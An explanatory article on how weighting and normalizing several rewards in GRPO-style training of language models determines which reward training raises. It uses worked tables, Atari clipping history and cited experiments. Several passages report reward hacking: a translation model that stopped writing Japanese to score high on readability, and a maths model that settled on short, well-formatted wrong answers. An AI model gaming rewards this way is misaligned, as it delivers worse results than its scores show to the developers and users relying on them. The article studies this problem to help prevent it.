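# How Scaling and Normalizing Several Rewards Decides Which One a Model Exploits

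## Why does the scale of a reward matter when a model is trained on several?

Reinforcement learning is a stage of language-model training in which the model writes responses to prompts, a scoring function gives each response a number, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers increasingly use more than one score. For example, a mathematics model may earn one for a correct answer, another for keeping to a format and a third for brevity. The algorithm needs a single number per response, so developers have to combine the scores, which rarely share a unit. Rescaling the scores before adding them determines how many points of one make up for losing a point of another, and so influences which score training raises when the model cannot raise them all.

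Researchers call the model in training the *policy* and treat it as a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt. A *reward model* is any function that gives a response a number, and *reward* can mean either the function or the number. Some reward models are ordinary programs, such as one that checks the final answer and returns 0 or 1. Others are neural networks fitted to human judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard method, in which people compare two responses to the same prompt and the network learns to score responses so that the difference between two scores predicts which response people prefer. A one-point lead predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. Adding 50 points to every score doesn't change these predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary, and one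 point on this scale has no fixed relation to one point from a correctness check.

Such scores are nevertheless added together. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a first model on two equally weighted rewards, one for correct answers and one for putting the reasoning inside designated tags. On general prompts, its successor's reward was the sum of a learned preference score, a format reward and the proportion of words in the target language. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes how, when yes-or-no rubric items are combined with continuous scores from a learned model, the rewards with larger numerical ranges dominate the total and can mask smaller ones that matter more.

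### One training step with one reward

Much of the work on combining rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second large network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, the *group*, and takes their average reward as the expectation. Each response then receives an *advantage*:

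A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes four responses, and a reward model scores them 1, 2, 2 and 5. The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. (Some implementations divide by one less than the group size when they compute the standard deviation, which shrinks all four advantages by the same factor.) The update makes the last response more likely and the other three less likely. The two responses that scored 2 become less likely, even though their scores are positive and not the lowest, because they are below the group mean.

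The change in probabilities is easy to calculate if the policy is just a table with one adjustable number, a logit, for each response. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a training step then changes each logit by the step size times the advantage, divided by the group size. With a step size of 0.1, the odds of the best response against the worst rise by about 7%. A real network shares its parameters among all responses, so the changes are less regular, but the advantage still determines how strongly the step pushes each response's probability up or down.

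This calculation uses only the differences between scores within the group. If the reward model added 1,000 to every score, the mean would also rise by 1,000 and the advantages would not change. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the advantages either, because the standard deviation is also multiplied by ten. If all four responses get the same score, however high, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups that contain at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

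### What changes with a second reward

With a single reward, then, GRPO cancels the scale. With two it does not. Take four new responses, score them for correctness (0 or 1) and for readability (0 to 100), and add the two scores, first as they stand and then with readability divided by 100:

| Response | Correctness | Readability | Advantage, raw sum | Advantage, readability ÷ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
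| A | 1 | 40 | −1.16 | +0.93 |
| B | 0 | 60 | +0.50 | −1.12 |
| C | 1 | 45 | −0.72 | +1.06 |
| D | 0 | 70 | +1.38 | −0.87 |

Training on the raw sum makes the two wrong answers more likely, while training on the rescaled sum makes the two correct ones more likely, even though the responses and the judgments about them are the same in both cases. The two sums differ in their *exchange rate*, the amount of one reward that offsets the loss of one unit of another. A correct answer is worth one point of readability in the raw sum and a hundred points after the division.

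The *optimization pressure* on a reward measures how closely the update follows it. It is the correlation, across the group, between the reward and the advantage, and *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare ways of combining rewards. The pressure is close to 1 when the update favours responses that score high on the reward, near 0 when the reward makes no systematic difference, and negative when the update favours responses that score low on it. In the table, the pressure on correctness goes from −0.94 to +0.99 when the readability reward is scaled down by a factor of 100. A reward can show high pressure merely because it rises and falls with another reward that drives the update. The measure also doesn't capture how readily the policy finds responses that score better, so an *easy* reward, one the policy can raise quickly and reliably, may overtake a harder one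 under equal pressure.

Developers can intervene at two points before the update. They can multiply each reward by a weight, and they can normalize, that is, put scores on a common scale. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation is one normalization among several; others use the lowest and highest values, the ranks, or an estimate of the best attainable score. Writing z for the first of these, applied within the group, there are two orders of operation for rewards r₁ and r₂ with weights w₁ and w₂:

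- add, then normalize: A = z(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)
- normalize, then add: A = w₁z(r₁) + w₂z(r₂)

Plain GRPO adds the rewards first and then normalizes the total, as in the table. This doesn't correct a mismatch of units, because the larger numbers have already shaped the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *GDPO* that adding first is the usual practice, and that it can also erase the difference between earning one reward and earning several. Suppose there are two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, and the worse response earns neither. Adding first gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the better response earns one reward or both. Normalizing each reward first gives ±0.71 if it earns one and ±1.41 if it earns both.

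Liu and colleagues also argue that normalizing each reward before adding them restores a training signal in groups where every response has the same total, but their own example doesn't support this. In it, three responses earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Each reward yields non-zero advantages, but the two sets are equal and opposite, so they cancel when added with equal weights. This always happens with two rewards and tied totals, so only unequal weights would leave a signal.

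The remaining term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. PPO pipelines usually subtract the penalty from the reward, so a response is scored by its reward minus β times the logarithm of how many times more likely it has become. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) derives this form. With this design, scale matters even for a single reward, because multiplying the reward by ten makes the penalty ten times weaker relative to it. *DeepSeekMath* puts the penalty in the training loss instead, where it does not pass through the normalization. The normalized advantages have the same spread whatever the reward's units, so changing the units no longer weakens the penalty.

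Developers often set the KL penalty low. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04, while DeepSeek-AI used 0.001 for *DeepSeek-R1* and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. *Reasoning Curriculum* omits the penalty to encourage exploration. Such settings leave the policy largely free to shift toward whichever outputs have high advantages.

### Flaws, easy rewards and trade-offs

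*Reward hacking* means raising the reward used in training while what the designers wanted gets worse. When a model is trained on several rewards, people use the term for situations that have different causes and need different fixes.

In the plainest case, the policy exploits a flaw in a reward. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability, which penalized difficult Japanese words. Under plain GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to avoid those words by writing no Japanese at all. One of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability, while a model trained with per-reward normalization scored 0.40 for a Japanese translation of the same passage. Both models were trained with the same flawed readability score, so the scaling helped determine whether the flaw did any damage. DeepSeek-AI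 found a different kind of flaw in a learned helpfulness reward, which kept rising while the model's results on programming contests fell. They used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps.

A policy can also maximize a valid reward until the main task suffers, because that reward is easier to earn. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) summed rewards for accuracy, format and length with equal weights. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973, out of a possible 3, while accuracy dropped from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had settled on short, well-formatted wrong answers. The format and length rewards were measuring the right things, so fixing either would not have helped.

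The third possibility is a trade-off that the designers accept. Without a reward for staying in one language, the reasoning of DeepSeek's models drifted into a mixture of languages. In a test on a smaller model, adding the reward kept the language stable, left mathematics results about the same and slightly lowered coding results. DeepSeek-AI kept the reward because people find the output easier to read. As in the previous case, a capability fell slightly as a reward rose, but here the developers had measured the drop and considered it acceptable.

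Whether a model is exploiting an easy reward or making an acceptable trade-off therefore depends on what the designers want, which has to be stated separately from the training reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking based on this distinction. It compares a proxy reward, which is used in training, with a true reward, and calls the pair hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true one. When all possible policies are considered, nearly every pair is hackable, apart from trivial cases.

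Li and colleagues use a simple model with a correctness reward and a brevity reward to show how the true goal determines whether an outcome counts as hacking. One behaviour always earns the brevity reward. The other attempts the problem and succeeds with probability ρ, leaving aside responses that would satisfy both rewards. Training on the plain sum ends with the first behaviour. If the true goal gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, that outcome is hacking whenever ρ exceeds one ninth. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is hacking only when ρ exceeds two thirds, and on harder problems short guesses are the best policy.

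When Yuan and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with fixed equal weights on its rewards, its average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 55.9 to 37.5, while the average of its accuracy, format and length scores rose from 46.0 to 75.4. Their remedy, which shifts the weights during training, reached 60.7 in accuracy but only 66.8 on the combined average. Fixed weights were therefore the worse choice for mathematics but the better one for the equal mixture of scores that the weights specified.

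Even when the goal is stated, whether a run counts as hacking depends on what its result is compared with. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, count a run as hacking only if the true reward ends below that of a base policy, in practice usually the model before reinforcement learning, and only if the proxy tracked the true reward on that policy's behaviour. This threshold changes the classification of one experiment by Li and colleagues, who rewarded a Qwen model for correct answers and for responses under 200 tokens. The model's responses shrank to nine tokens on average, and its rate of solving a problem within four attempts ended at 0.220, compared with 0.634 after training on correctness alone. Before reinforcement learning, the rate was only 0.076. Judged by correctness, the run is therefore not hacking under the base-policy threshold, even though the model gained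 much less than it did when trained on correctness alone.

### Clipped rewards in Atari games

Researchers saw reward scale affect behaviour well before language models, in programs that learned to play Atari video games. Some games have single-digit scores and others have scores in the thousands, so one learning rate could not suit them all. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), dealt with this by replacing every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. The paper warned that the agent could then no longer tell large rewards from small ones. Later versions of DQN clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1.

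van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, spelled out the consequence: an agent with clipped rewards maximizes roughly how often it scores, and the size of the scores drops out. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can bring 1,600 points and eating a pellet far fewer, but after clipping both count as 1. The clipped agent showed no preference for ghosts.

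PopArt instead leaves the rewards unchanged and rescales what the network learns to predict, the expected sum of future rewards. It keeps running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of these prediction targets and uses them to normalize the targets. Whenever the estimates change, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions, converted back to game points, don't change. This makes learning easier while the agent still optimizes the true score. With PopArt, the Ms. Pac-Man agent learned to hunt ghosts.

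Training on the true objective, rather than the one distorted by clipping, did not always bring higher scores. Across 57 games, PopArt matched or beat clipping in 32, and the median gain was 0.4%. In Time Pilot, the PopArt agent went straight for the valuable mothership, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and earned more in the long run. van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the agents looking only a dozen or so seconds ahead.

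The benefit was clearer when one agent learned all 57 games. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), an agent without clipping or normalization had a median score near 0% of the human level, and PopArt raised it to 101%. Later agents mostly used a function that compresses large values instead, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

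PopArt could change the scale without changing the goal because each game had only one score. Subtracting a constant from a single score and dividing by a positive number does not change which action is best, whereas clipping erases the differences between large and small rewards. When a response earns several rewards, dividing each reward by its own standard deviation still preserves how responses rank on each one, but it can reverse how they rank on the sum.

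## How do the four common normalizations change the same scores?

Multi-criteria decision-making (MCDM) compares options, such as countries or product designs, on several measures at once. Its analysts were putting incompatible measurements on a common scale long before anyone trained language models. *Addressing Methodological Sensitivity in MCDM with a Systematic Pipeline Approach* (2025) cites a survey that counted 31 ways of doing this, and studies in which the choice of method affected 20% to 40% of the final rankings. Min-max, z-score, rank and ceiling-relative normalization matter most for rewards, and they produce three different winners from the same five responses.

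### The formulas

In the table, x is the score of one response on one reward.

| Normalization | Formula | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | The lowest and highest scores |
| Z-score | (x − mean) / standard deviation | The average and the spread |
| Rank | Number of other responses with a lower score | The order only |
| Ceiling-relative | x / ceiling | The highest attainable score |

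Min-max normalization turns the lowest score into 0 and the highest into 1, and places the others in proportion. Moonshot AI used it for response length when training its reasoning model Kimi k1.5. According to *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), a correct response earns 0.5 minus its normalized length, which gives +0.5 if it is the shortest in its group and −0.5 if it is the longest. A wrong response earns the same amount or zero, whichever is lower. The range of lengths is always scaled to 1, however far apart the extremes are. A correct response therefore loses a full point for ten extra tokens when the group runs from 1,000 to 1,010 tokens, but for 9,000 extra tokens when it runs from 1,000 to 10,000.

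A z-score is the number of standard deviations a score lies above or below the mean. It is undefined when every response earns the same reward, because calculating it means dividing by the standard deviation, which is then zero. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) sets the result to zero in that case, while *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds a millionth to the standard deviation before dividing. The added constant makes almost no difference to ordinary scores, but it would halve the z-scores of a reward whose standard deviation was a millionth.

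One version of rank normalization counts how many other responses each one beats, which gives scores from 4 down to 0 in a group of five. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) instead spaces the advantages evenly from +2 for the best response to −2 for the worst, and *HumorGen* (2026), a method for training models to write humour, uses a range of +1 to −1. All three versions put the responses in the same order, even after a developer adds up the ranks from several rewards with fixed weights, but they differ in the size of the update. For a group of G responses, the GOPO advantages have a variance of 4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1)), which is 1.71 for a group of eight, whereas z-scores have a variance of 1. Ties need a separate rule, and yes-or-no rewards always produce them in groups of three or more.

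Ceiling-relative normalization divides each score by the highest value thought attainable, such as full marks on a test. Decision analysts call this distance to a reference. The 2008 *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also allows the reference to be a policy target, an outside benchmark or the top scorer in the group. It warns that the top scorer may be an unreliable outlier.

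Min-max, z-score and ceiling-relative normalization are all linear, because each subtracts one constant from a score and divides the result by another. *Step 4 Normalisation* (Domínguez-Torreiro, 2023) uses one formula for both min-max and distance to a reference. The formula divides a score's height above a lower "goalpost" by the distance between the lower and upper goalposts, which can be the extremes in the data or values fixed beforehand. Linear formulas keep the gaps between scores in proportion, while ranking turns every gap into a whole number of places.

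### Five responses and three winners

Suppose the policy writes five responses to one prompt. One reward model scores their accuracy from 0 to 1, another scores their readability from 0 to 10, and the two rewards have equal weight. In the four normalized columns, the first number is for accuracy and the second is for readability. The z-scores use population standard deviations of 0.154 for accuracy and 0.845 for readability. The totals may differ from the sums shown because of rounding.

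| Response | Accuracy | Readability | Raw sum | Min-max | Z-score | Rank | Ceiling-relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 7.0 | 7.60 | 1.00 + 0.00 = 1.00 | 1.99 − 0.92 = 1.07 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30 |
| B | 0.24 | 8.6 | 8.84 | 0.10 + 0.80 = 0.90 | −0.35 + 0.97 = 0.62 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0.24 + 0.86 = 1.10 |
| C | 0.22 | 7.2 | 7.42 | 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 | −0.48 − 0.69 = −1.17 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 0.22 + 0.72 = 0.94 |
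| D | 0.21 | 9.0 | 9.21 | 0.025 + 1.00 = 1.025 | −0.55 + 1.44 = 0.90 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0.21 + 0.90 = 1.11 |
| E | 0.20 | 7.1 | 7.30 | 0.00 + 0.05 = 0.05 | −0.61 − 0.80 = −1.42 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.20 + 0.71 = 0.91 |
| Winner | | | D | D | A | B | A |

The raw sum picks D because readability has the larger numbers. The responses differ by at most 0.4 points in accuracy but by up to 2 points in readability, so A's big lead in accuracy adds little to its total.

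Under the linear methods, whether A or D scores higher depends on what each reward is divided by. A leads by 0.39 in accuracy and D leads by 2.0 in readability, so A wins if the readability divisor is more than about 5.13 times the accuracy divisor. Min-max divides by the ranges, 2.0 and 0.4, which have a ratio of 5, so D wins narrowly. The standard deviations have a ratio of 5.5, so A wins narrowly. The ceilings, 10 and 1, have a ratio of 10, so A wins easily.

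Min-max scaling ranks D above A only because D is 0.01 more accurate than E, the least accurate response. A is the most accurate and the least readable, so it scores exactly 1. D scores 1 for being the most readable, plus 0.025 for its accuracy lead over E.

B wins only under ranks, because it comes second on both rewards. It trails A by 0.36 in accuracy, but under ranks that gap counts as one place, the same as the 0.01 gap between D and E. B could not win under any linear rescaling, because it beats D only when the readability divisor is more than 13.3 times the accuracy divisor, and A beats B whenever that ratio is above 4.4.

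If GRPO receives these totals, it compares each one with the group mean rather than rewarding only the winner. With the raw sum, A, the most accurate response, falls below the mean and gets an advantage of −0.60, so the update makes it less likely. With ranks, A's total equals the mean, so its advantage is zero. The other three normalizations give A, B and D positive advantages. Min-max gives A +0.87 and D +0.93, while z-scores give them +1.00 and +0.84, so the change of winner makes little difference to the update here.

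### Which changes of scale leave the result alone?

If the readability model scored out of 100 instead of 10, none of the four normalized columns would change, as long as the developers also changed the ceiling to 100. If the scale ran from −5 to 5 instead, min-max, z-scores and ranks would still give the same totals, but dividing by the ceiling would not. With the new ceiling of 5, A would total 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00 and D would total 0.21 + 0.80 = 1.01, so D would win.

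The JRC handbook scores two imaginary countries on temperature and humidity by dividing each figure by the leading country's. Between 2003 and 2004, country A's overall score rises slightly if the temperatures are in Celsius and falls slightly if they are in Fahrenheit, because the two scales put zero in different places. The scores from a reward model trained on human comparisons also have an arbitrary zero, so dividing them by a ceiling makes sense only after subtracting a floor.

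Min-max and z-scores adjust to any unit, so they don't show whether the differences between values are large or small. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the example of 0, 0, ε and 2ε, which have the same z-scores as 0, 0, 1 and 2 however small ε is. With only two values, the higher gets a z-score of +1 and the lower −1, no matter how far apart they are. Dividing by a maximum preserves more of this information. *Selected multi-criteria decision-making methods and their applications to product and system design* (2024) points out that nearly equal values then all stay close to 1, whereas min-max still spreads them from 0 to 1.

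Ranks don't change when scores are transformed in a way that keeps their order, such as squaring positive scores or taking their logarithms. Choi and colleagues consider this an advantage for learned rewards. Reward models learn from comparisons between pairs of responses, so they identify the better response more reliably than they measure how much better it is. *HumorGen*, by contrast, started with z-scores because its scores were Elo ratings, which summarize the results of many pairwise contests, and the gaps between ratings showed how strongly one candidate was preferred.

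Adding ranks also assumes that every place is worth the same. The JRC handbook ranks 23 countries by average years of schooling. Italy is two places above Singapore and Slovenia with a lead of 0.1 years, while Finland is only one place above Israel with a lead of 0.4 years. Domínguez-Torreiro cautions that equal gaps in rank need not represent equal differences in performance.

### What does one extreme score do?

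A's accuracy is already an outlier, since the other four responses score between 0.20 and 0.24. Suppose A improves further, from 0.60 to 1.00.

With ceiling-relative scores, A's total rises from 1.30 to 1.70 and the other totals stay the same. With ranks, no totals change because A was already first in accuracy before the improvement, so B still wins.

Under min-max, A's total also stays at 1.00. The accuracy range doubles, which halves the scores of B, C and D on that reward, and D still wins with 1.0125. A can't overtake D by becoming more accurate. A's total never exceeds 1, and D's stays slightly above 1 because D is more accurate than E.

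With z-scores, A's lead over D shrinks from 0.17 to 0.15, even though A has improved and D has stayed the same. In a group of n responses, no z-score based on the population standard deviation can exceed the square root of n − 1, which is 2 for five responses. A's accuracy z-score was already 1.99, so it had almost no room to rise, while the larger standard deviation pulled D's negative z-score closer to zero.

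An outlier can also decide a contest between two other responses. If E were gibberish with a readability of 0, the readability range would grow from 2 to 9 points. Min-max would then give A 1.78 and D 1.025, and A would win. (Adding a sixth response can have the same effect.)

Min-max normalization gives rewards equal ranges but not necessarily equal variances, because an outlier can compress the other scores. Domínguez-Torreiro applies it to the employment rates and long-term unemployment rates of 27 European countries. Both measures then run from 0 to 1, but their variances are 0.08 and 0.05. Long-term unemployment varies less because Greece's rate of 7.7%, against an average of 2.15%, stretches the range and leaves most other countries bunched near the top.

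Statisticians often trim outliers before normalizing. The Environmental Sustainability Index pulls values beyond the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles back to those limits. This is hard to do in a group of eight responses, where each response is 12.5% of the data. *HumorGen* clipped the top two candidates before computing z-scores, but the advantages remained strongly skewed. Switching to ranks moved the median advantage from −0.48 to zero.

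Ranks have the opposite weakness, because small changes matter when scores are close together. If A's readability rose from 7.0 to 7.25, A would move past both E and C, and its total would rise from 4 to 6, tying it with B.

### Where do the statistics come from?

The lowest score, the mean and the standard deviation depend on which scores go into the calculation. Developers can take them from the group, from the whole batch of prompts in a training step, from a running average over many steps, or from a reference fixed in advance. Changing this source can change the winner, just as changing the formula can.

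If min-max takes its limits from the scales, 0 to 1 for accuracy and 0 to 10 for readability, it is the same as dividing each score by its highest possible value, and the winner changes from D to A. *Towards Explainable TOPSIS* (Susmaga, Szczęch and Brzezinski, 2023) uses fixed limits of this kind for TOPSIS, a popular ranking method, partly because they prevent the order of two options from depending on which others are present.

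Z-scores can also change the winner in the other direction, from A to D. Suppose other prompts in the batch have a wider mix of good and bad answers, so that the standard deviation across the batch is 0.30 for accuracy and still 0.845 for readability. If developers subtract the group mean but divide by these batch standard deviations, A's total drops from 1.07 to 0.10 and D's rises from 0.90 to 1.16. Dividing by group standard deviations gives each prompt its own divisors, so the same gain in accuracy can offset different losses of readability on different prompts.

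Whether the standard deviation comes from the group or the batch also determines how much each prompt contributes to the update. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that, with group statistics, the squared advantages add up to the same total for every group in which rewards differ. With batch statistics, a group contributes in proportion to its share of the variance in rewards. The choice matters little for yes-or-no rewards. In a group of eight with at least one success and one failure, the standard deviation is between 0.354 and 0.535, so the choice changes the relative scale of two groups' advantages by at most a factor of 1.51.

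Graded rewards have no such limit. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both groups get the same z-scores, although the quality gap is ten times larger in the first. Dividing by a single standard deviation computed across both groups would preserve the tenfold difference.

The mean and the standard deviation can be calculated from different sets of responses. Subtracting the batch mean favours responses to easy prompts, because a mediocre answer to an easy question may still score above the batch average. Subtracting the group mean compares each response only with others to the same prompt. In *Part I*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore kept the group mean and compared the group and batch standard deviations on mathematics problems, using Qwen models with four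 and eight billion parameters. The batch standard deviation gave better accuracy at both sizes, which they attribute to smaller and more stable updates.

*Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's paper on its reasoning model, found less of a difference. Test results and growth in response length were similar whether the company normalized within each group, within a minibatch (part of a batch) or not at all. It chose minibatches because group statistics give extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. Both comparisons normalized advantages computed from a single total reward, so they don't show how the source of the statistics affects the balance between several rewards.

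A larger sample makes the estimates steadier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, warns that statistics from small minibatches can be noisy. A running average, such as the one PopArt kept for Atari scores, uses even more data, but it lags when the policy changes quickly.

For yes-or-no rewards, the group standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the proportion of successes. BNPO, from Wang and colleagues, replaces this fixed curve with an adjustable one that it refits in every batch. It does this separately for each reward, then averages the results. GDPO, from Liu and colleagues, normalizes each reward with group statistics, then normalizes the sum across the batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

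*Rubric Curriculum RL* converts two bonus rewards to z-scores across the batch, multiplies each by 0.1, and adds them to a main quality reward that keeps its original scale. This makes the two bonuses comparable, but their influence relative to the main reward still depends on how much the main reward varies.

Many developers may never make these choices explicitly. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of a widely used open-source training library, offers group scaling, batch scaling or no scaling. By default, it adds the rewards and then divides by the group standard deviation. Developers have to change the settings to use batch statistics or per-reward normalization.

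A fixed reference keeps scores comparable as the policy changes during training. The JRC handbook discusses the same issue for countries tracked over several years. If analysts take the minimum and maximum from a starting year, later scores can exceed 1. If they use all years, new data can change the extremes and force them to recalculate the old scores. Likewise, if developers fixed the readability limits at 7 and 9 from the first batch, a later response with a readability of 9.6 would score 1.3.

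Developers can also fix only the divisor. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* subtracts the group mean and multiplies the result by 6 for every prompt. In a test against group z-scores, this led to faster improvement and higher peak rewards. With a fixed multiplier, a reward loses influence as the responses in a group become more alike, whereas group z-scores keep its spread at 1 as long as any scores differ.

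## Which reward steers training when raw scores are added?

When developers add raw scores, the reward whose scores vary most within a group of responses usually steers the update. A reward's average doesn't matter, because GRPO subtracts the group mean. If every response in a group earns 95 out of 100 for politeness, the politeness reward has no effect on the advantages, and a correctness reward of 0 or 1 can determine them entirely.

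Ichihara and colleagues turned this into a formula. Their first theorem gives the optimization pressure on reward i, meaning its correlation with the advantage, when GRPO normalizes the plain sum:

pressure on reward i = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ σᵢ)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of reward i's covariances with all the other rewards. The equation follows because the advantage is the total minus a constant, divided by σ, so its covariance with reward i is the total's covariance with reward i divided by σ. The total's covariance with reward i is σᵢ², from reward i itself, plus Xᵢ, from the other rewards. The theorem assumes an infinitely large group, but the same equation holds in a small group if every quantity is computed from that group.

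If the rewards are uncorrelated, Xᵢ is zero and the pressure is σᵢ/σ. The paper simulates two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their variances add up to 26, so the total has a standard deviation of about 5.10, and the pressures are 1/5.10 = 0.20 and 5/5.10 = 0.98. The first reward accounts for 4% of the variance in the advantages.

The paper's proposed method, MO-GRPO, converts each reward to z-scores within the group before adding them. A second theorem gives the pressure then as (1 + Zᵢ) / √(K + Y), where K is the number of rewards, Zᵢ is the sum of reward i's correlations with the others, and Y is the sum of all the Zᵢ. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this is 1/√K, so the two rewards in the example get 0.71 each.

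### What the covariance term does

Rewards are rarely uncorrelated. The table applies both theorems to the same two rewards at different correlations.

| Correlation between the rewards | Raw sum, reward with SD 1 | Raw sum, reward with SD 5 | Z-scores, either reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| −0.2 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| −0.5 | −0.33 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

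The wider reward gets nearly the same pressure in every row. The narrower one does well only if it agrees with the wider one. Training on the raw sum pushes the narrower reward down once the correlation falls below −0.2, which is minus the ratio of the narrower reward's standard deviation to the wider one's. This happened to correctness in the opening example, where readability ran from 0 to 100. Correctness had a variance of only 0.25, but its covariance with readability was −5.63, so the pressure on it was −0.94.

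With two z-scored rewards, the pressures are always equal and never negative. With three, they can differ, and one can be negative. For example, if two rewards have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and −0.6 with a third, z-scoring gives the similar pair a pressure of 0.81 each and the third −0.13. Two overlapping rewards can therefore outweigh a third even when all three have equal spreads.

### A bandit with one very noisy reward

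Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on a multi-armed bandit, a standard toy problem in which a policy chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts. Each of the 50 arms had a true value drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and every pull returned three rewards. The first was the arm's true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. The second had noise with a standard deviation of 1 and subtracted a tenth of the first reward, which made the two negatively correlated. The third had noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The policy, a small neural network, sampled eight pulls per group for 5,000 steps, and the researchers ran the experiment with five random seeds.

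MO-GRPO raised all three rewards and reached a better policy sooner than GRPO or Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The other two methods raised the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all.

On average, all three rewards favour the same arms, so the policy had no trade-off to make. In the raw sum, noise obscured the useful information. If the policy picks arms at random and the groups are large, the advantage's correlation with an arm's true value is about 0.30 under the raw sum and about 0.91 after per-reward normalization. Normalization helped because the reward with the widest spread was also the least informative. If the narrow rewards had been the noisy ones, equalizing the spreads would have amplified their noise.

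### Readable translations that are not in Japanese

In the English-to-Japanese translation experiments, the rewards did conflict. Ichihara and colleagues trained three models of about three billion parameters each and tested them on the WMT-24 translation benchmark. The accuracy reward was BLEURT, a learned score for how closely a translation matches a reference in meaning, and the readability reward was jReadability. GPT-4o-mini, which played no part in training, then compared each model's translations from before and after training, considering both accuracy and readability. A win rate of 50% for the trained model would mean no improvement.

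Each cell gives BLEURT, then jReadability, then the win rate.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.65, 0.67 | 0.60, 0.90, 35.6% | 0.63, 0.77, 42.6% | 0.66, 0.69, 68.8% |
| Sarashina | 0.66, 0.70 | 0.62, 0.86, 66.0% | 0.67, 0.73, 68.4% | 0.69, 0.76, 76.8% |
| Qwen | 0.67, 0.66 | 0.65, 0.74, 53.0% | 0.67, 0.66, 69.6% | 0.67, 0.67, 88.8% |

The Llama model trained with GRPO stopped writing Japanese. Its average readability rose to 0.90 while its translation quality fell to 0.60, and the judge preferred the untrained model. With MO-GRPO, readability was 0.69 and translation quality was 0.66, both slightly higher than the untrained model's scores.

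The results for the other two models are less clear. GRPO also lowered Sarashina's BLEURT score, yet the judge still preferred its translations to the original ones 66% of the time, so the gain in readability may have outweighed the drop in BLEURT. Qwen's scores barely changed under MO-GRPO, but its win rate was 88.8%. The judge must have been responding to something that neither reward captured, so it is hard to attribute the win to a better balance between them.

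Llama's readability scores varied more than its BLEURT scores, which fits the theorem. The standard deviations were 0.225 for readability and 0.093 for BLEURT on social-media posts, and 0.161 and 0.047 on transcribed speech. These figures cover translations of different passages, so the spread within a group, where every translation is of the same passage, may differ. If the ratio within a group were about 3, the pressures on uncorrelated rewards would be 0.95 for readability and 0.32 for BLEURT, and GRPO would push BLEURT down if the correlation were below −0.33. The correlation was negative during MO-GRPO training, though far from −1.

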